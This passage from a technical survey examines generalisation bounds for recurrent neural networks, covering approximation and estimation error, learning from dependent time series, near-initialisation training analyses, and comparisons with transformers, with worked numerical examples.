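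The constants are very large. In the same example, the smallest permitted network, with $I = J = 1$, has depth 1,194 and width $2.4 \times 10^{11}$, because the width contains the factor $3^{d_x t}$. Its error bound is 171,000 times the constant that bounds the target and its derivatives. A network that always outputs zero has an error no larger than that constant, so the theorem guarantees an improvement on the zero network only once $IJ$ passes about $10^{13}$.

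### Estimation error without weight norms

For the estimation error, Jiao and colleagues need a covering number. They limit the output to the range from $-\bar y$ to $\bar y$, which four ReLU units can enforce, and measure distance only on the $n$ training sequences. The logarithm of the covering number at scale $\epsilon$ is then at most of order

$$d_h^2 L^2 \log(\max\{d_h, L\})\, \log(\bar y n/\epsilon).$$

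The weights can be any size because the conversion makes it possible to use known pseudo-dimension bounds for feedforward ReLU networks, which do not depend on weight size. The output must still be capped, because a finite set of functions cannot cover an unbounded range of values.

A stack of $L$ layers has on the order of $L d_h^2$ weights, so this count has one more factor of $L$ than the volume count. The extra factor comes from dropping the norm limits. The sequence length increases the count further because the unrolled network is $2t-1$ times as wide and $t$ times as deep, which multiplies the count by 36,100 at $t = 10$. Jiao and colleagues treat that multiplier as a constant because $t$ stays fixed while $n$ grows.

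Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, prove a similar bound for networks whose recurrent matrix is block-diagonal. Such a network consists of many small recurrent networks that run side by side, usually with two hidden units each, and a final layer that combines their states. Their training sequences are independent, and the estimation error is at most of order

$$\frac{d_h^2 L^2 \log(\max\{d_h, L\})}{n}\,(\log n)^5$$

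plus half the approximation error. They also obtain the same approximation rate as for full matrices.

At width 128, blocks of size two reduce the recurrent weights per layer from 16,384 to 256, but the bound does not improve, because it does not depend on the block size. Blocks of size two seem to lose little in practice. Real-valued blocks of size one can only make a linear memory fade or alternate in sign, while blocks of size two can also make it oscillate at any frequency. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, the test error fell sharply when the block size went from one to two and hardly changed after that. On images of handwritten digits presented as shuffled sequences of pixels, the block-diagonal network classified 93.9% correctly and the vanilla network 90.3%, although the extra combining layer may explain part of the difference.

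### Balancing the two errors

Write $m = d_h L$ for width times depth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimation error is $m^2/n$ and the squared approximation error is $m^{-4s/(d_x t)}$. The first rises with $m$ and the second falls, and they are equal at

$$m = n^{\,d_x t/(2 d_x t + 4s)}, \qquad \text{which gives an excess risk of order} \qquad n^{-2s/(d_x t + 2s)} .$$

With $d_x = 1$, $t = 10$ and $s = 2$, the excess risk falls as $n^{-2/7}$, so halving it takes about 11 times as much data ($2^{7/2}$). For a million sequences, $m$ is about 139 and the excess risk is about 0.019 in these units.

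Only the product of width and depth matters, so the theory does not determine whether a network should be wide or deep. At fixed depth, a width of order 139 means about 19,000 weights, while at fixed width, a depth of order 139 means only of order 139 weights. The deep network needs fewer weights because each one stores more information, much as the constructions in the section on sequence length stored labels in the digits of a number. Its estimation error is no smaller, because the complexity of a ReLU network grows with its depth as well as with its number of weights.

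The bounds also contain large logarithmic factors, $(\log n)^6$ in Jiao and colleagues' bound for independent observations and $(\log n)^{10}$ in Cai and colleagues'. In the example, $n^{-2/7}(\log n)^{10}$ first drops below 1 at about $10^{79}$ sequences. For feedforward networks, these factors come from the proofs, since Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, reaches the same rate without logarithms, using weights below a fixed constant. This also suggests that the recurrent construction has huge weights because it shares weights across time steps, not because the target function requires them.

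Cai and colleagues prove their bound for $n$ at least of order $d_h^2 L^2 \log(\max\{d_h, L\})$, a condition equally far from practice. In the example, even the smallest network that their approximation theorem covers would need more than $10^{28}$ sequences. The network's width contains a factor of $3^{d_x t}$, and squaring the width puts $9^{d_x t}$ into the estimation error. They point out that their approximation error depends only polynomially on the number of inputs, whereas some earlier results had an exponential factor.

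The recipe also requires the smoothness $s$, which nobody knows. Brown (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, makes this point about the analogous theorem for feedforward networks and does not offer the formula as a tuning rule. A cautious user can assume a lower smoothness than the true one. For a million sequences, assuming $s = 1$ when $s = 2$ raises $m$ from 139 to 316 and the guaranteed excess risk from 0.019 to 0.1. Practitioners mostly use cross-validation instead, training networks of several sizes and comparing them on held-out data. Brown cites a forecast of daily COVID-19 cases made with a network chosen this way from depths of 1 to 15 layers and widths of 5 to 30.

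### What long sequences cost

The number of time steps enters the exponent, so its effect is drastic. The table keeps $d_x = 1$ and $s = 2$.

| Length $t$ | Excess risk falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-4/5}$ | 2.4 times |
| 10 | $n^{-2/7}$ | 11 times |
| 40 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times |
| 100 | $n^{-1/26}$ | 67 million times |

With 50 input coordinates and 40 steps, the last column would be about $10^{151}$. The error falls faster for smoother targets, but smoothness has to grow in proportion to sequence length to keep the same rate. Keeping the exponent at $2/7$ for 40 steps requires $s = 8$.

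No method can avoid this, because Stone proved in 1982 that $n^{-2s/(d_x t + 2s)}$ is the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee for every $s$-smooth target. We can see why by dividing the space of input sequences into small cubes of side $\epsilon$ and giving the target a bump in each cube, pointing up or down at random. Smoothness allows a height of about $\epsilon^s$. Each cube contains about $n\epsilon^{d_x t}$ training sequences, and averaging their noisy labels identifies the bump's direction only if $n\epsilon^{d_x t} \cdot \epsilon^{2s}$ is at least about 1. When $\epsilon$ is just too small to meet this condition, every method gets a good part of the bumps wrong, at a squared error of about $\epsilon^{2s} = n^{-2s/(d_x t + 2s)}$.

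According to *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026), transformers, which process a whole sequence at once, attain the same exponent. The difficulty therefore comes from the class of targets rather than from recurrence. In this class, a sequence of 40 numbers is a point in 40-dimensional space, and the label can depend on that point in any smooth way.

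Targets with more structure are far easier to learn. *On the rate of convergence of a deep recurrent neural network estimate* (2020) assumes that the target is a recursion: a smooth function updates a single number at every step, and the label depends on that number and the latest input. The rate is then the same as for a function of $d_x + 1$ inputs, whatever the sequence length. With $d_x = 1$ and $s = 2$, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so halving the excess risk takes 2.8 times the data. The constants may still grow with $t$, since the theorem allows each step of the recursion to magnify errors by a factor above 1.

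Recursive targets are one example of targets built by composing functions that each take only a few inputs. For such compositions, the rate depends on the number of inputs to each function rather than the total number, as *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (2026) shows for feedforward networks. A function that combines 40 inputs two at a time, with $s = 2$ at every stage, again gives a rate of $n^{-2/3}$. In the extreme case, the target is itself a recurrent network of a known, fixed size, and the well-specified rate of order $p \log n/n$ applies.

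### Trading size against weight magnitude

Width and depth are one way to make a class richer. Allowing larger or more precise weights is another, and Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, work out the exchange rate for feedforward networks of fixed depth. For $d$ inputs, smoothness $s \le 1$, width $m$ and weights no larger than $T$, the smallest possible worst-case error is of order

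$$\big[m^2 \log(e\,m\,T)\big]^{-s/d} .$$

If each weight has $B$ bits instead, the error is of order $(m^2 B)^{-s/d}$, where $m^2 B$ is roughly the total number of bits in the network. The lower limit is intuitive because a network with a given number of bits can represent only a limited number of functions, and approximating every smooth target closely requires a large number of them.

Balancing this against the estimation error fixes the total number of bits but not how many weights they are spread over. With ten inputs, $s = 1$ and a million examples, the total is about 100,000 bits, ignoring constants. A network of width 224 then needs 2 bits per weight, while one of width 23 needs 189 bits per weight or, in terms of magnitude, weights of up to about $10^{80}$.

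This exchange depends on an unusual activation function, which follows an exponential curve for negative inputs and a triangular wave for positive ones. Larger weights make the wave oscillate faster, so a fixed number of units can approximate increasingly complicated targets. Li and colleagues note that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid cannot do this. At a fixed width and depth, they can produce only a bounded number of oscillations, and some error remains however large the weights are. A ReLU recurrent network avoids this limit only because running longer makes the unrolled network deeper, as in the fixed-size construction of Abadie and colleagues.

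Increasing the width tenfold multiplies the estimation error by about a hundred, whereas $T$ enters that error only through a logarithm. The norms also enter the volume count only through a logarithm.

### Learning from one long series

In most time-series problems, the data are one long recording rather than thousands of separate sequences. Jiao and colleagues cut a series of $n$ observations into $n - t + 1$ overlapping windows of length $t$. Neighbouring windows share most of their observations, and even windows that do not overlap may depend on each other.

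The standard assumption is that dependence fades with distance. Its measure is called β-mixing in the literature, and simply mixing here, since $\beta$ already stands for the growth factor. The mixing coefficient at distance $k$ is

$$\mathrm{mix}(k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{A}\, \big|P(A \mid \text{past}) - P(A)\big|\Big],$$

where $A$ ranges over all events that lie at least $k$ steps in the future. It is the most that knowledge of the past can change any such probability, averaged over pasts. Consider a switch that changes between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is on now, it is on $k$ steps later with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (0.8)^k$, so $\mathrm{mix}(k) = \tfrac12 (0.8)^k$. That is 0.054 after 10 steps and 0.000007 after 50.

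Blocking uses this decay to recover nearly independent sequences. Cut the series into $n/t$ blocks of length $t$ and keep every $l$-th block. The remaining $n/(tl)$ blocks lie $(l-1)t + 1$ steps apart. A proof can replace them with fully independent blocks if it accepts an additional error of about

$$\frac{n}{tl}\; \mathrm{mix}\big((l-1)t + 1\big).$$

For the switch, with 100,000 observations, $t = 10$ and $l = 6$, this error is 0.0095, and the series is equivalent to about 1,670 independent sequences. Jiao and colleagues repeat the argument for each of the $l$ possible starting blocks, so the blocks discarded in one repetition are used in another.

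If the mixing coefficient falls exponentially, $l$ only has to grow like a power of $\log n$. The excess risk is then of order $n^{-2s/(d_x t + 2s)}$ up to logarithms, the same rate as for independent data. If it falls only like $k^{-r}$, which Jiao and colleagues call algebraic mixing, the gaps must be much longer, and the rate becomes

$$n^{-2rs/((r+1)d_x t + (2r+4)s)} .$$

For the example with $d_x t = 10$ and $s = 2$, the consequences are as follows.

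| Mixing | Excess risk falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1}$ | $n^{-0.125}$ | 256 times |
| $k^{-3}$ | $n^{-0.2}$ | 32 times |
| $k^{-10}$ | $n^{-0.253}$ | 15 times |
| exponential | $n^{-0.286}$ | 11 times |

Jiao and colleagues describe the algebraic rate as suboptimal, so the slowdown may come from the proof. Brown's bound for feedforward networks has a slightly larger exponent, which can come arbitrarily close to $r/(r+1)$ times the one for independent data. At $r = 1$ this limit is 0.143, compared with 0.125 for Jiao and colleagues. But Brown's bound holds with high probability, while Jiao and colleagues bound the average excess risk. Adding Brown's failure probability to the bound and choosing the gaps to balance the two terms gives exactly the exponent of Jiao and colleagues. Brown's theorem does cover more kinds of data, including unbounded observations and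 series whose distribution has not yet settled from its starting point.

### Effective sample size

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, apply blocking to temporal convolutional networks, which use convolutions along the series instead of a hidden state. They keep one window, called an anchor, from each block and apply a norm-based bound to the anchors. The bound contains the square root of the depth and the product of the layers' norms, so it depends on weight norms, unlike the bound of Jiao and colleagues.

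Their example is a series in which each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus noise. With $\rho = 0.8$ and about 18,000 windows of length 32, the anchors must be 78 steps apart, which leaves 230 of them. At $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence term of the standard inequality is 0.27 for 230 anchors, compared with 0.03 for 18,000 independent windows. In their experiments, the full bound was orders of magnitude larger than the measured gaps.

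The theorem compares the risk with the average loss on the anchors alone, whereas training uses every window. Gahtan and Bronstein write that closing this gap would take further assumptions or a different estimator. Shifting the starting point avoids both, because it gives 78 sets of anchors that together contain every window. The average loss on all windows is then the average of the losses on these sets, so if the bound holds for each set, it holds for all the data. The bound is more likely to fail for at least one set than for any particular set, but wider spacing compensates for this and would still leave about 150 anchors per set.

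A classical formula puts the effective sample size of such a series at $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is 2,000 for 18,000 observations at $\rho = 0.8$. Gahtan and Bronstein compared series with an effective size of 2,000 and found a mean gap of 0.018 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.074 at $\rho = 0.2$. They suggest that convolutional networks can exploit the regularity of strongly dependent data. The evidence is weaker than they report, because their printed means and standard deviations, from 12 runs each, imply a p-value of about 0.04 rather than one below 0.001.

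A simpler explanation is also possible: the formula describes how precisely the mean of a series can be estimated, which is a different task from predicting the next value. The noise is new at every step, however strong the dependence, so a linear prediction fitted by least squares has an excess risk of about the noise variance divided by $n$, regardless of $\rho$. To reach the same effective size, the series with $\rho = 0.8$ needed 18,000 observations and the series with $\rho = 0.2$ needed 3,000. Six times as much data should make the gap about six times smaller, and the measured gap was about four times smaller.

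## Guarantees for the networks that gradient descent finds

The bounds so far cover all networks within given limits on width and weights, but they do not show that training reaches a low empirical risk, or predict the norms of the trained network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, explain why theorems about training do not fill this gap by themselves. A penalty can keep the growth factor $\beta$ at or below 1, but it is unclear whether stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly chosen training sequence, still finds a low training loss. Without the penalty, gradient descent provably fits the training set if the network is wide enough. But such a network has very many weights and may well have $\beta$ above 1, where norm-based bounds become enormous.

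Allen-Zhu and Li get round this by analysing a very wide ReLU network that training hardly moves from its random starting weights.

### A random network is steadier than its norms suggest

The entries of $U$ start as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $2/d_h$. For large $d_h$ the spectral norm of such a matrix is close to $2\sqrt2$, so $\beta$ starts at about 2.83. Over 40 steps, $c_t$ is then about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

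The hidden state keeps roughly the same length from step to step. For a fixed vector $h$, multiplying by $U$ about doubles the squared length and ReLU then about halves it, so a typical step preserves length. This argument doesn't directly cover a recurrent network, where $h$ itself depends on $U$, but Allen-Zhu and Li show that the conclusion still holds. If the first input has length 1 and the others at most $1/t$, then with high probability the state's length stays close to a value between 1 and 2 at every step.

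The hidden state is also much less sensitive to the weights than in the worst case. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) quotes a limit of order $t^6$ on the hidden state's sensitivity to small changes in $U$ near the random initialisation. For 40 steps, $t^6$ is about $4 \times 10^9$, while $b_t$ at $\beta = 2.83$ is about $9 \times 10^{18}$.

### Nearly linear in the weights

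Write $U = U_0 + U'$, where $U_0$ is the random start and $U'$ the change made by training. Then

$$f(X; U_0 + U') \approx f(X; U_0) + \langle U', G(X) \rangle ,$$

where $G(X)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $U$ at the start, and the angle brackets mean the sum of products of matching entries. The right-hand side is linear in $U'$, though not in $X$.

If the weights in $V$ for a single output are of order 1, the gradient has a Frobenius norm of order $\sqrt{d_h}$. A change with $\|U'\|_F = r/\sqrt{d_h}$ can then already move the output by order $r$, so each weight has to move less in a wider network.

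For large $d_h$, the main error in the approximation comes from units that switch on or off. Before the ReLU, the $d_h$ units have values of typical size $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, and $U'$ changes the vector of these values by a length of order $r/\sqrt{d_h}$. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the units switches. The easiest to switch are those closest to zero, with values up to order $s/\sqrt{d_h}$, and switching all of them takes a change of squared length $s d_h \cdot s^2/d_h = s^3$. So $s$ is at most of order $(r^2/d_h)^{1/3}$. The output weights of these units have a combined length of $\sqrt{s d_h}$, which limits the error to order

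$$\sqrt{s d_h} \cdot \frac{r}{\sqrt{d_h}} = r\sqrt{s} = \frac{r^{4/3}}{d_h^{1/6}} .$$

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bound with the same powers of $r$ and $d_h$ and an extra factor of $P^7$, where $P = 100\, t\, d_y \log d_h$. Even ignoring $P^7$, halving the error requires 64 times the width.

The earlier complexity bound for linear predictors, norm limit times input size divided by $\sqrt n$, now applies with the gradients as inputs. If their norms are at most $g\sqrt{d_h}$, the bound is

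$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d_h}} \cdot \frac{g\sqrt{d_h}}{\sqrt n} = \frac{r g}{\sqrt n} .$$

The width cancels, whereas in the assembled norm-and-width bound the complexity grows with $\sqrt p$. The starting network adds nothing to the complexity because it is a single function chosen before seeing the data. In the full result, $g$ is polynomial in $t$ and $\log d_h$, and the bound has an additional term for the error of the linear approximation.

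### How far training has to move

The bound is only useful if a small $r$ is enough to fit the data. In the linear model the smallest change that produces the outputs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ on the training set has

$$r = \sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{\langle G(X_i), G(X_j) \rangle}{d_h} .$$

Here $y$ is the desired change from the starting output. The matrix $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two sequences are for the network. Take two sequences with $K_{11} = K_{22} = 1$ and $K_{12} = 0.99$. If both have the label 1, then $r = 1.0$. If the labels are 1 and −1, then $r = 14.1$, because the change has to separate two sequences that are almost the same by this measure. So this analysis gives a smaller error bound when similar sequences tend to share labels than when labels are random. A bound that covers all networks within fixed norm limits has the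 same complexity term for both kinds of labels.

### Sums over single inputs

Allen-Zhu and Li train only $U$ and leave $W$ and $V$ at their random values. At step $j$ the target is a sum of smooth functions of single earlier inputs,

$$F_j(X) = \sum_{i<j} \sum_{a=1}^{k} \phi_{ija}(w_{ija} \cdot x_i) ,$$

where each $w_{ija}$ is a vector of length 1. One example is checking whether a sequence of $a$s followed by $b$s contains equally many of each, by adding 1 for every $a$ and −1 for every $b$. The theorem bounds the risk, averaged over the networks that training passes through, by the lowest risk of any such function plus $\epsilon$. The comparison is with the best function of this form, not with the best recurrent network.

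The required width and sample size are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and in a complexity $C$, and the sample size depends on the width only through $\log d_h$. For $\phi(z) = \sum_i c_i z^i$, $C$ is at least $\sum_i (C_0\sqrt t)^i |c_i|$, where $C_0$ is a constant that Allen-Zhu and Li suggest setting to $10^4$. $C$ is polynomial in $t$ if $\phi$ is a polynomial of fixed degree, and of order $t^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ for functions such as tanh. Even for $\phi(z) = z^2$, with $t = 40$ and $C_0 = 10^4$, $C$ is at least $4 \times 10^9$. The number of training steps in the theorem contains $C^2/\epsilon^2$, which is then above $10^{21}$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

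One matrix $U$ must learn a different function for every position, even though the network receives no input indicating its position. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li point out that it must distinguish AAAB from AABA. The proof relies on the hidden state differing from step to step even when the inputs are the same. For each step $i$, it selects the units to which the previous hidden state contributes almost nothing. At step $i$ the input determines whether these units are on, so changes to their weights can encode a function of $x_i$. At other steps the hidden state dominates the input, and the effects of the same changes average out to nearly zero. This works only if the inputs are very small compared with the hidden state.

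### Functions of the whole sequence

Since this construction treats the hidden state as noise, it cannot learn a rule that combines inputs. One such rule is to accept a sequence of zeros and ones only if it contains exactly one 1. For two bits, any target $F$ of the additive form satisfies $F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$. To represent the rule, $F(0,1)$ and $F(1,0)$ would both have to be above some threshold and $F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)$ both at or below it, which would make the two sums unequal.

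In *Learning and Generalization in RNNs*, Panigrahi and Goyal (2021) extend the targets to sums of $k$ functions $\phi(w \cdot [x_1, \dots, x_t])$, where $w$ multiplies the whole sequence at once. This covers the rule above, because $(\text{number of ones} - 1)^2$ is a single quadratic term. They train $W$ as well as $U$.

Their main new idea is that the hidden state of a random network still contains all the inputs, and that a linear map can approximately recover them. To see this for one layer, let $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ be random Gaussian vectors. Then

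$$\frac{2}{m} \sum_{k=1}^m (\tau_k \cdot v)\, \text{ReLU}(\tau_k \cdot x) \approx v \cdot x ,$$

because $\text{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$ and the part with $|z|$ averages to zero by symmetry. The error falls as $1/\sqrt m$. Undoing $t$ steps this way would bring in the factor 2 at every step and make the error exponential in $t$. Panigrahi and Goyal avoid the factor by using the on/off pattern of one fixed reference sequence. The inputs are so small that they hardly change the pattern, and the error grows only polynomially.

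The theorem requires a width and a sample size polynomial in $t$, $k$, $1/\epsilon$ and the complexity. Here the complexity has a radius $R$ of order $1/\epsilon_x$ instead of $\sqrt t$, where $\epsilon_x$ is the length of the scaled inputs. The risk is at most the lowest risk in the class plus $\epsilon$ plus a remainder of $1/\text{poly}(P)$, which does not shrink with more data. Without the scaling, the error bound becomes exponential in $t$.

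Panigrahi and Goyal also state that their class can express PARITY, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd, with low complexity. This seems inconsistent with their definition of complexity. A polynomial of degree below $t$ in $t$ bits has no correlation with the parity of those bits, so only the Taylor terms of degree $t$ or more can correlate with it. The product $w \cdot x$ is at most $\sqrt t$, while the complexity weights the term of degree $i$ by at least $R^i$. So to reproduce parity as ±1, $k$ times the complexity must be at least $(R/\sqrt t)^t$. Since $R$ exceeds $t$, this lower bound is more than $10^{32}$ for 40 bits.

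### Larger inputs

In the additive result of Allen-Zhu and Li, the error contains $\epsilon_x^{1/3}$ times the complexity of the target. Reducing this term tenfold requires inputs a thousand times smaller, and a more complex target needs smaller inputs. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, remove this link between target complexity and input size by bounding $y^\top K^{-1} y$ directly. The starting entries of $W$ are still smaller than those of $U$ by a factor of $t^{3/2}$, or 253 for 40 steps, but this factor is the same for every target.

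The entries of $K$ depend on how similarly the output reacts to earlier hidden states for two different sequences. Bounding this similarity is the hard part of the proof. A simple estimate gives only a lower bound that halves at every step. Wang and colleagues prove that the similarity falls only polynomially in $t$, using the fact that the hidden states of different sequences become more alike as the sequences get longer.

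Their theorem covers binary classification with labels 1 and −1, and assumes that some target function $F^*$ in the function class satisfies $z F^*(X) \ge 1$ for every sequence $X$ with label $z$. The error rate, averaged over training, is of order $C^2/n$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the fast rate that the previous sections found for classes containing a network with zero risk. The width must be polynomial in $n$, $t$ and $C$. For a target with one squared term at one position, their formula gives $C = 3.3 \times 10^7$ at 40 steps, so an error rate of 10% requires about $10^{16}$ sequences, ignoring constants.

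Wang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of their complexity measure with $\arctan(z/2)$, which has infinite complexity in the earlier work. However, they evaluate the measure at radius 1, while the theorem uses a radius of at least $\sqrt t$. At that radius, the series diverges for any sequence of four or more steps.

They also cover functions of $N$ chosen inputs, such as $\phi(w \cdot [x_3, x_{30}])$. The bound is exponential in $N$ or in the distance between the first and last of these inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. For 40 steps, the factor that depends on $N$ is at least $6 \times 10^8$ for two inputs and $10^{44}$ for ten. The functions of Panigrahi and Goyal can depend on all the inputs without such a factor, but only with the stronger scaling.

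### Training error alone

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove something different: how wide a network must be for gradient descent to reach a training error of $\epsilon$. They do not bound the error on new sequences. Earlier results of this kind needed a width polynomial in $n$ and $t$, with exponents as large as 100. Theirs is of order

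$$\frac{\log(nt/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

times a polynomial in $t$ and in a memory factor $\mu$. Going from a thousand sequences to a million, with 40 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, raises the logarithm only from 13.6 to 20.5.

This saving requires a diagonal recurrent matrix, so that hidden units do not feed into one another, and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. The labels must come exactly from a system that an infinitely wide network of this kind can represent near its random start, whereas the older theorems guarantee a fit to any labels. After each step, if a weight is too far from its starting value, the algorithm moves it back towards that value. Plain gradient descent, which omits this correction, needs a width of order $1/\epsilon^3$.

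The memory factor stays bounded if the largest recurrent weight stays below $1/\rho$ throughout training, and otherwise grows exponentially with $t$. The largest weight of a diagonal matrix is its spectral norm, so this is again the condition $\beta < 1$, with the same trade-off between stability and memory.

Adding the volume count gives a generalisation guarantee, because the width and the norm limits are now known before training. The network has $d_h(d_x + 2)$ weights. If $\beta < 1$ and the outputs are clipped to a fixed range, about $d_x/\epsilon^4$ sequences are enough to reduce the generalisation gap to $\epsilon$, up to logarithms and powers of $t$.

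### Looking up inputs

In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) compare how many sequences different architectures need to learn one task. They assume unlimited computing power and do not analyse gradient descent. Each of the $t$ inputs in a sequence comes with a list of $q$ positions, and its label is a function of the inputs at those positions. With $q = 1$, the label at step $i$ might be $u \cdot x_{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the listed position and $u$ is an unknown unit vector. In the simple version of the task, every step has the same list.

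Their recurrent networks read the sequence in both directions, and a feedforward network computes the output from the two hidden states. In the simple version, each input arrives with the list, so the network can check whether the input is on it. The network adds only the listed inputs to the hidden state, which therefore never has to store more than $q$ of them. For norm-constrained networks that minimise the empirical risk, the excess error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, with a factor that depends on $t$ only through logarithms. One of the constraints limits the growth factor to $1 + 1/t$ per step, which keeps total growth over the sequence below a factor of $e$. Without this constraint, existing proofs give a sample size proportional to $t$.

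If every step has its own random list, any earlier input may still be needed, so the hidden state has to store them all. Let the hidden state have norm at most 1, let $V$ be the matrix that multiplies it before it enters the output network, and let $L$ be that network's Lipschitz constant. States whose images under $V$ are closer than about $1/L$ give nearly the same outputs. Storing $t$ numbers with fixed accuracy requires on the order of $e^{ct}$ distinguishable states, for some positive constant $c$. A volume argument then shows that $d_h$ must be at least of order $t/\log(1 + L^2 M_V^2)$.

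Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also state that the squared spectral norm of $V$ must be at least of order $t/(L^2 \log(1 + d_h))$. This cannot be right, because when $d_h$ is a large enough multiple of $t$, the unit ball contains $e^{ct}$ points that are at least 1 apart. A network can use one point for each rounded sequence, since the result allows any rule for updating the state. Each answer is then a function of the state with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and $V$ can be the identity matrix, with spectral norm 1. The Frobenius norm, however, must be at least of order $\sqrt t/L$, because Sudakov's inequality, a standard link between covering numbers and Gaussian averages, implies that the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states is at most of order $L^2\|V\|_F^2$. The identity matrix satisfies this, as its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{d_h}$.

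The lower bound on sample size uses the Frobenius norm of all the weights together, so it should still hold after this correction. It applies when the chosen network has the smallest norm among all those whose training loss is within a given tolerance of the minimum. Each training sequence supplies the label of one random position, and a network can memorise $n$ such labels with a norm polynomial in $n$. A network that performs the task on new sequences needs a norm that grows as a power of $t$, because it has to store its input. If $n$ is below $t^c$, for some unspecified small constant $c$, memorising requires a smaller norm than performing the task, and the risk stays above a fixed level.

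The storage requirement gives good solutions large norms, but the failure also depends on the preference for small norms. A recurrent network with a large enough memory already built in would only have to learn $u$, which would take about $d_x$ labels. The theorem does not cover other ways of choosing a network, such as gradient descent.

### The comparison with transformers

A transformer keeps every input available, so it does not need to store the sequence in a state of fixed size. Its attention layer computes weighted averages of all the inputs, and each input's weight depends exponentially on its score. To pick out one input among $t$, the layer must give it a score that exceeds the others by about $\log t$ plus a constant. Keeping the total weight of the others below 1% requires a lead of 11.5 for a thousand inputs and 18.4 for a million. The norm therefore grows only logarithmically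 with length.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove an upper bound for a one-layer transformer with $q$ attention heads, each of which looks up one position. For a linear function with $q = 1$ and ten input coordinates, the formula gives about 12,000 sequences for an excess error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming clipped outputs. A transformer with too few heads may be unable to learn the task even with unlimited data. For one nonlinear function with $q = 10$ and $d_x = 100$, a single head leaves at least 89% of the variance unexplained.

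Feedforward networks whose first layer mixes all inputs do worst. On the simple version with $q = 1$, where the labels have variance 1, their risk is at least $1 - n/(t d_x)$. With a thousand steps and ten coordinates, training on 5,000 sequences leaves at least half the variance unexplained, whatever the width. The table shows how the required sample size depends on $t$.

| Network | Same list at every step | Different lists |
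|---|---|---|
| Transformer with $q$ heads | logarithmic factors | logarithmic factors |
| Recurrent | logarithmic factors | at least $t^c$, for minimum norm |
| Feedforward | at least $t\,d_x$ | at least $t\,d_x$ |

Experiments with a standard gradient method gave the same ordering. As sequences grew, recurrent networks needed only somewhat more data than transformers on the simple task, but far more on the general task. However, the target on the general task was a squared error of 0.7. If the labels have variance 1, as in the theorems, a network can reach this target by explaining only 30% of the variance, so the experiment compares how much data the networks need to begin learning the task rather than to master it.

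### Width, movement and sequence length

The near-initialisation proofs require widths far beyond those of any real network, and no theorem covers the widths that people use. For 40 steps, one output and $r = 1$, Allen-Zhu and Li's bound on the error of the linear approximation falls below 1 only at about $10^{268}$ hidden units, taking its unspecified constant as 1. This width is so large because the proofs count powers of $t$ crudely, and a real network may be nearly linear at much smaller widths.

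A more basic restriction is that the weights must stay close to their starting values. The starting matrix has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{2d_h}$, so with a million hidden units and $r = 100$, training changes the matrix by 0.007%. The network keeps its random initial features and only learns how to combine them. All four analyses also treat a single recurrent layer without gates. Panigrahi and Goyal, and Wang and colleagues, leave gated networks such as the LSTM to future work.

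Parity shows how much this restriction can matter. By the calculation above, the requirements for learning it near the random start grow exponentially with the number of bits, but *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) reports that ordinary recurrent networks learn the parity of a stream of bits. With enough training data, the networks switched abruptly to correct answers on sequences of any length. During training, hidden states that stood for equivalent histories merged until the network worked like a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this with an approximate theory of how the hidden states move, not with a bound on risk. Panigrahi and Goyal noted in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no work on generalisation in recurrent networks covered sequences longer than those in the training data.
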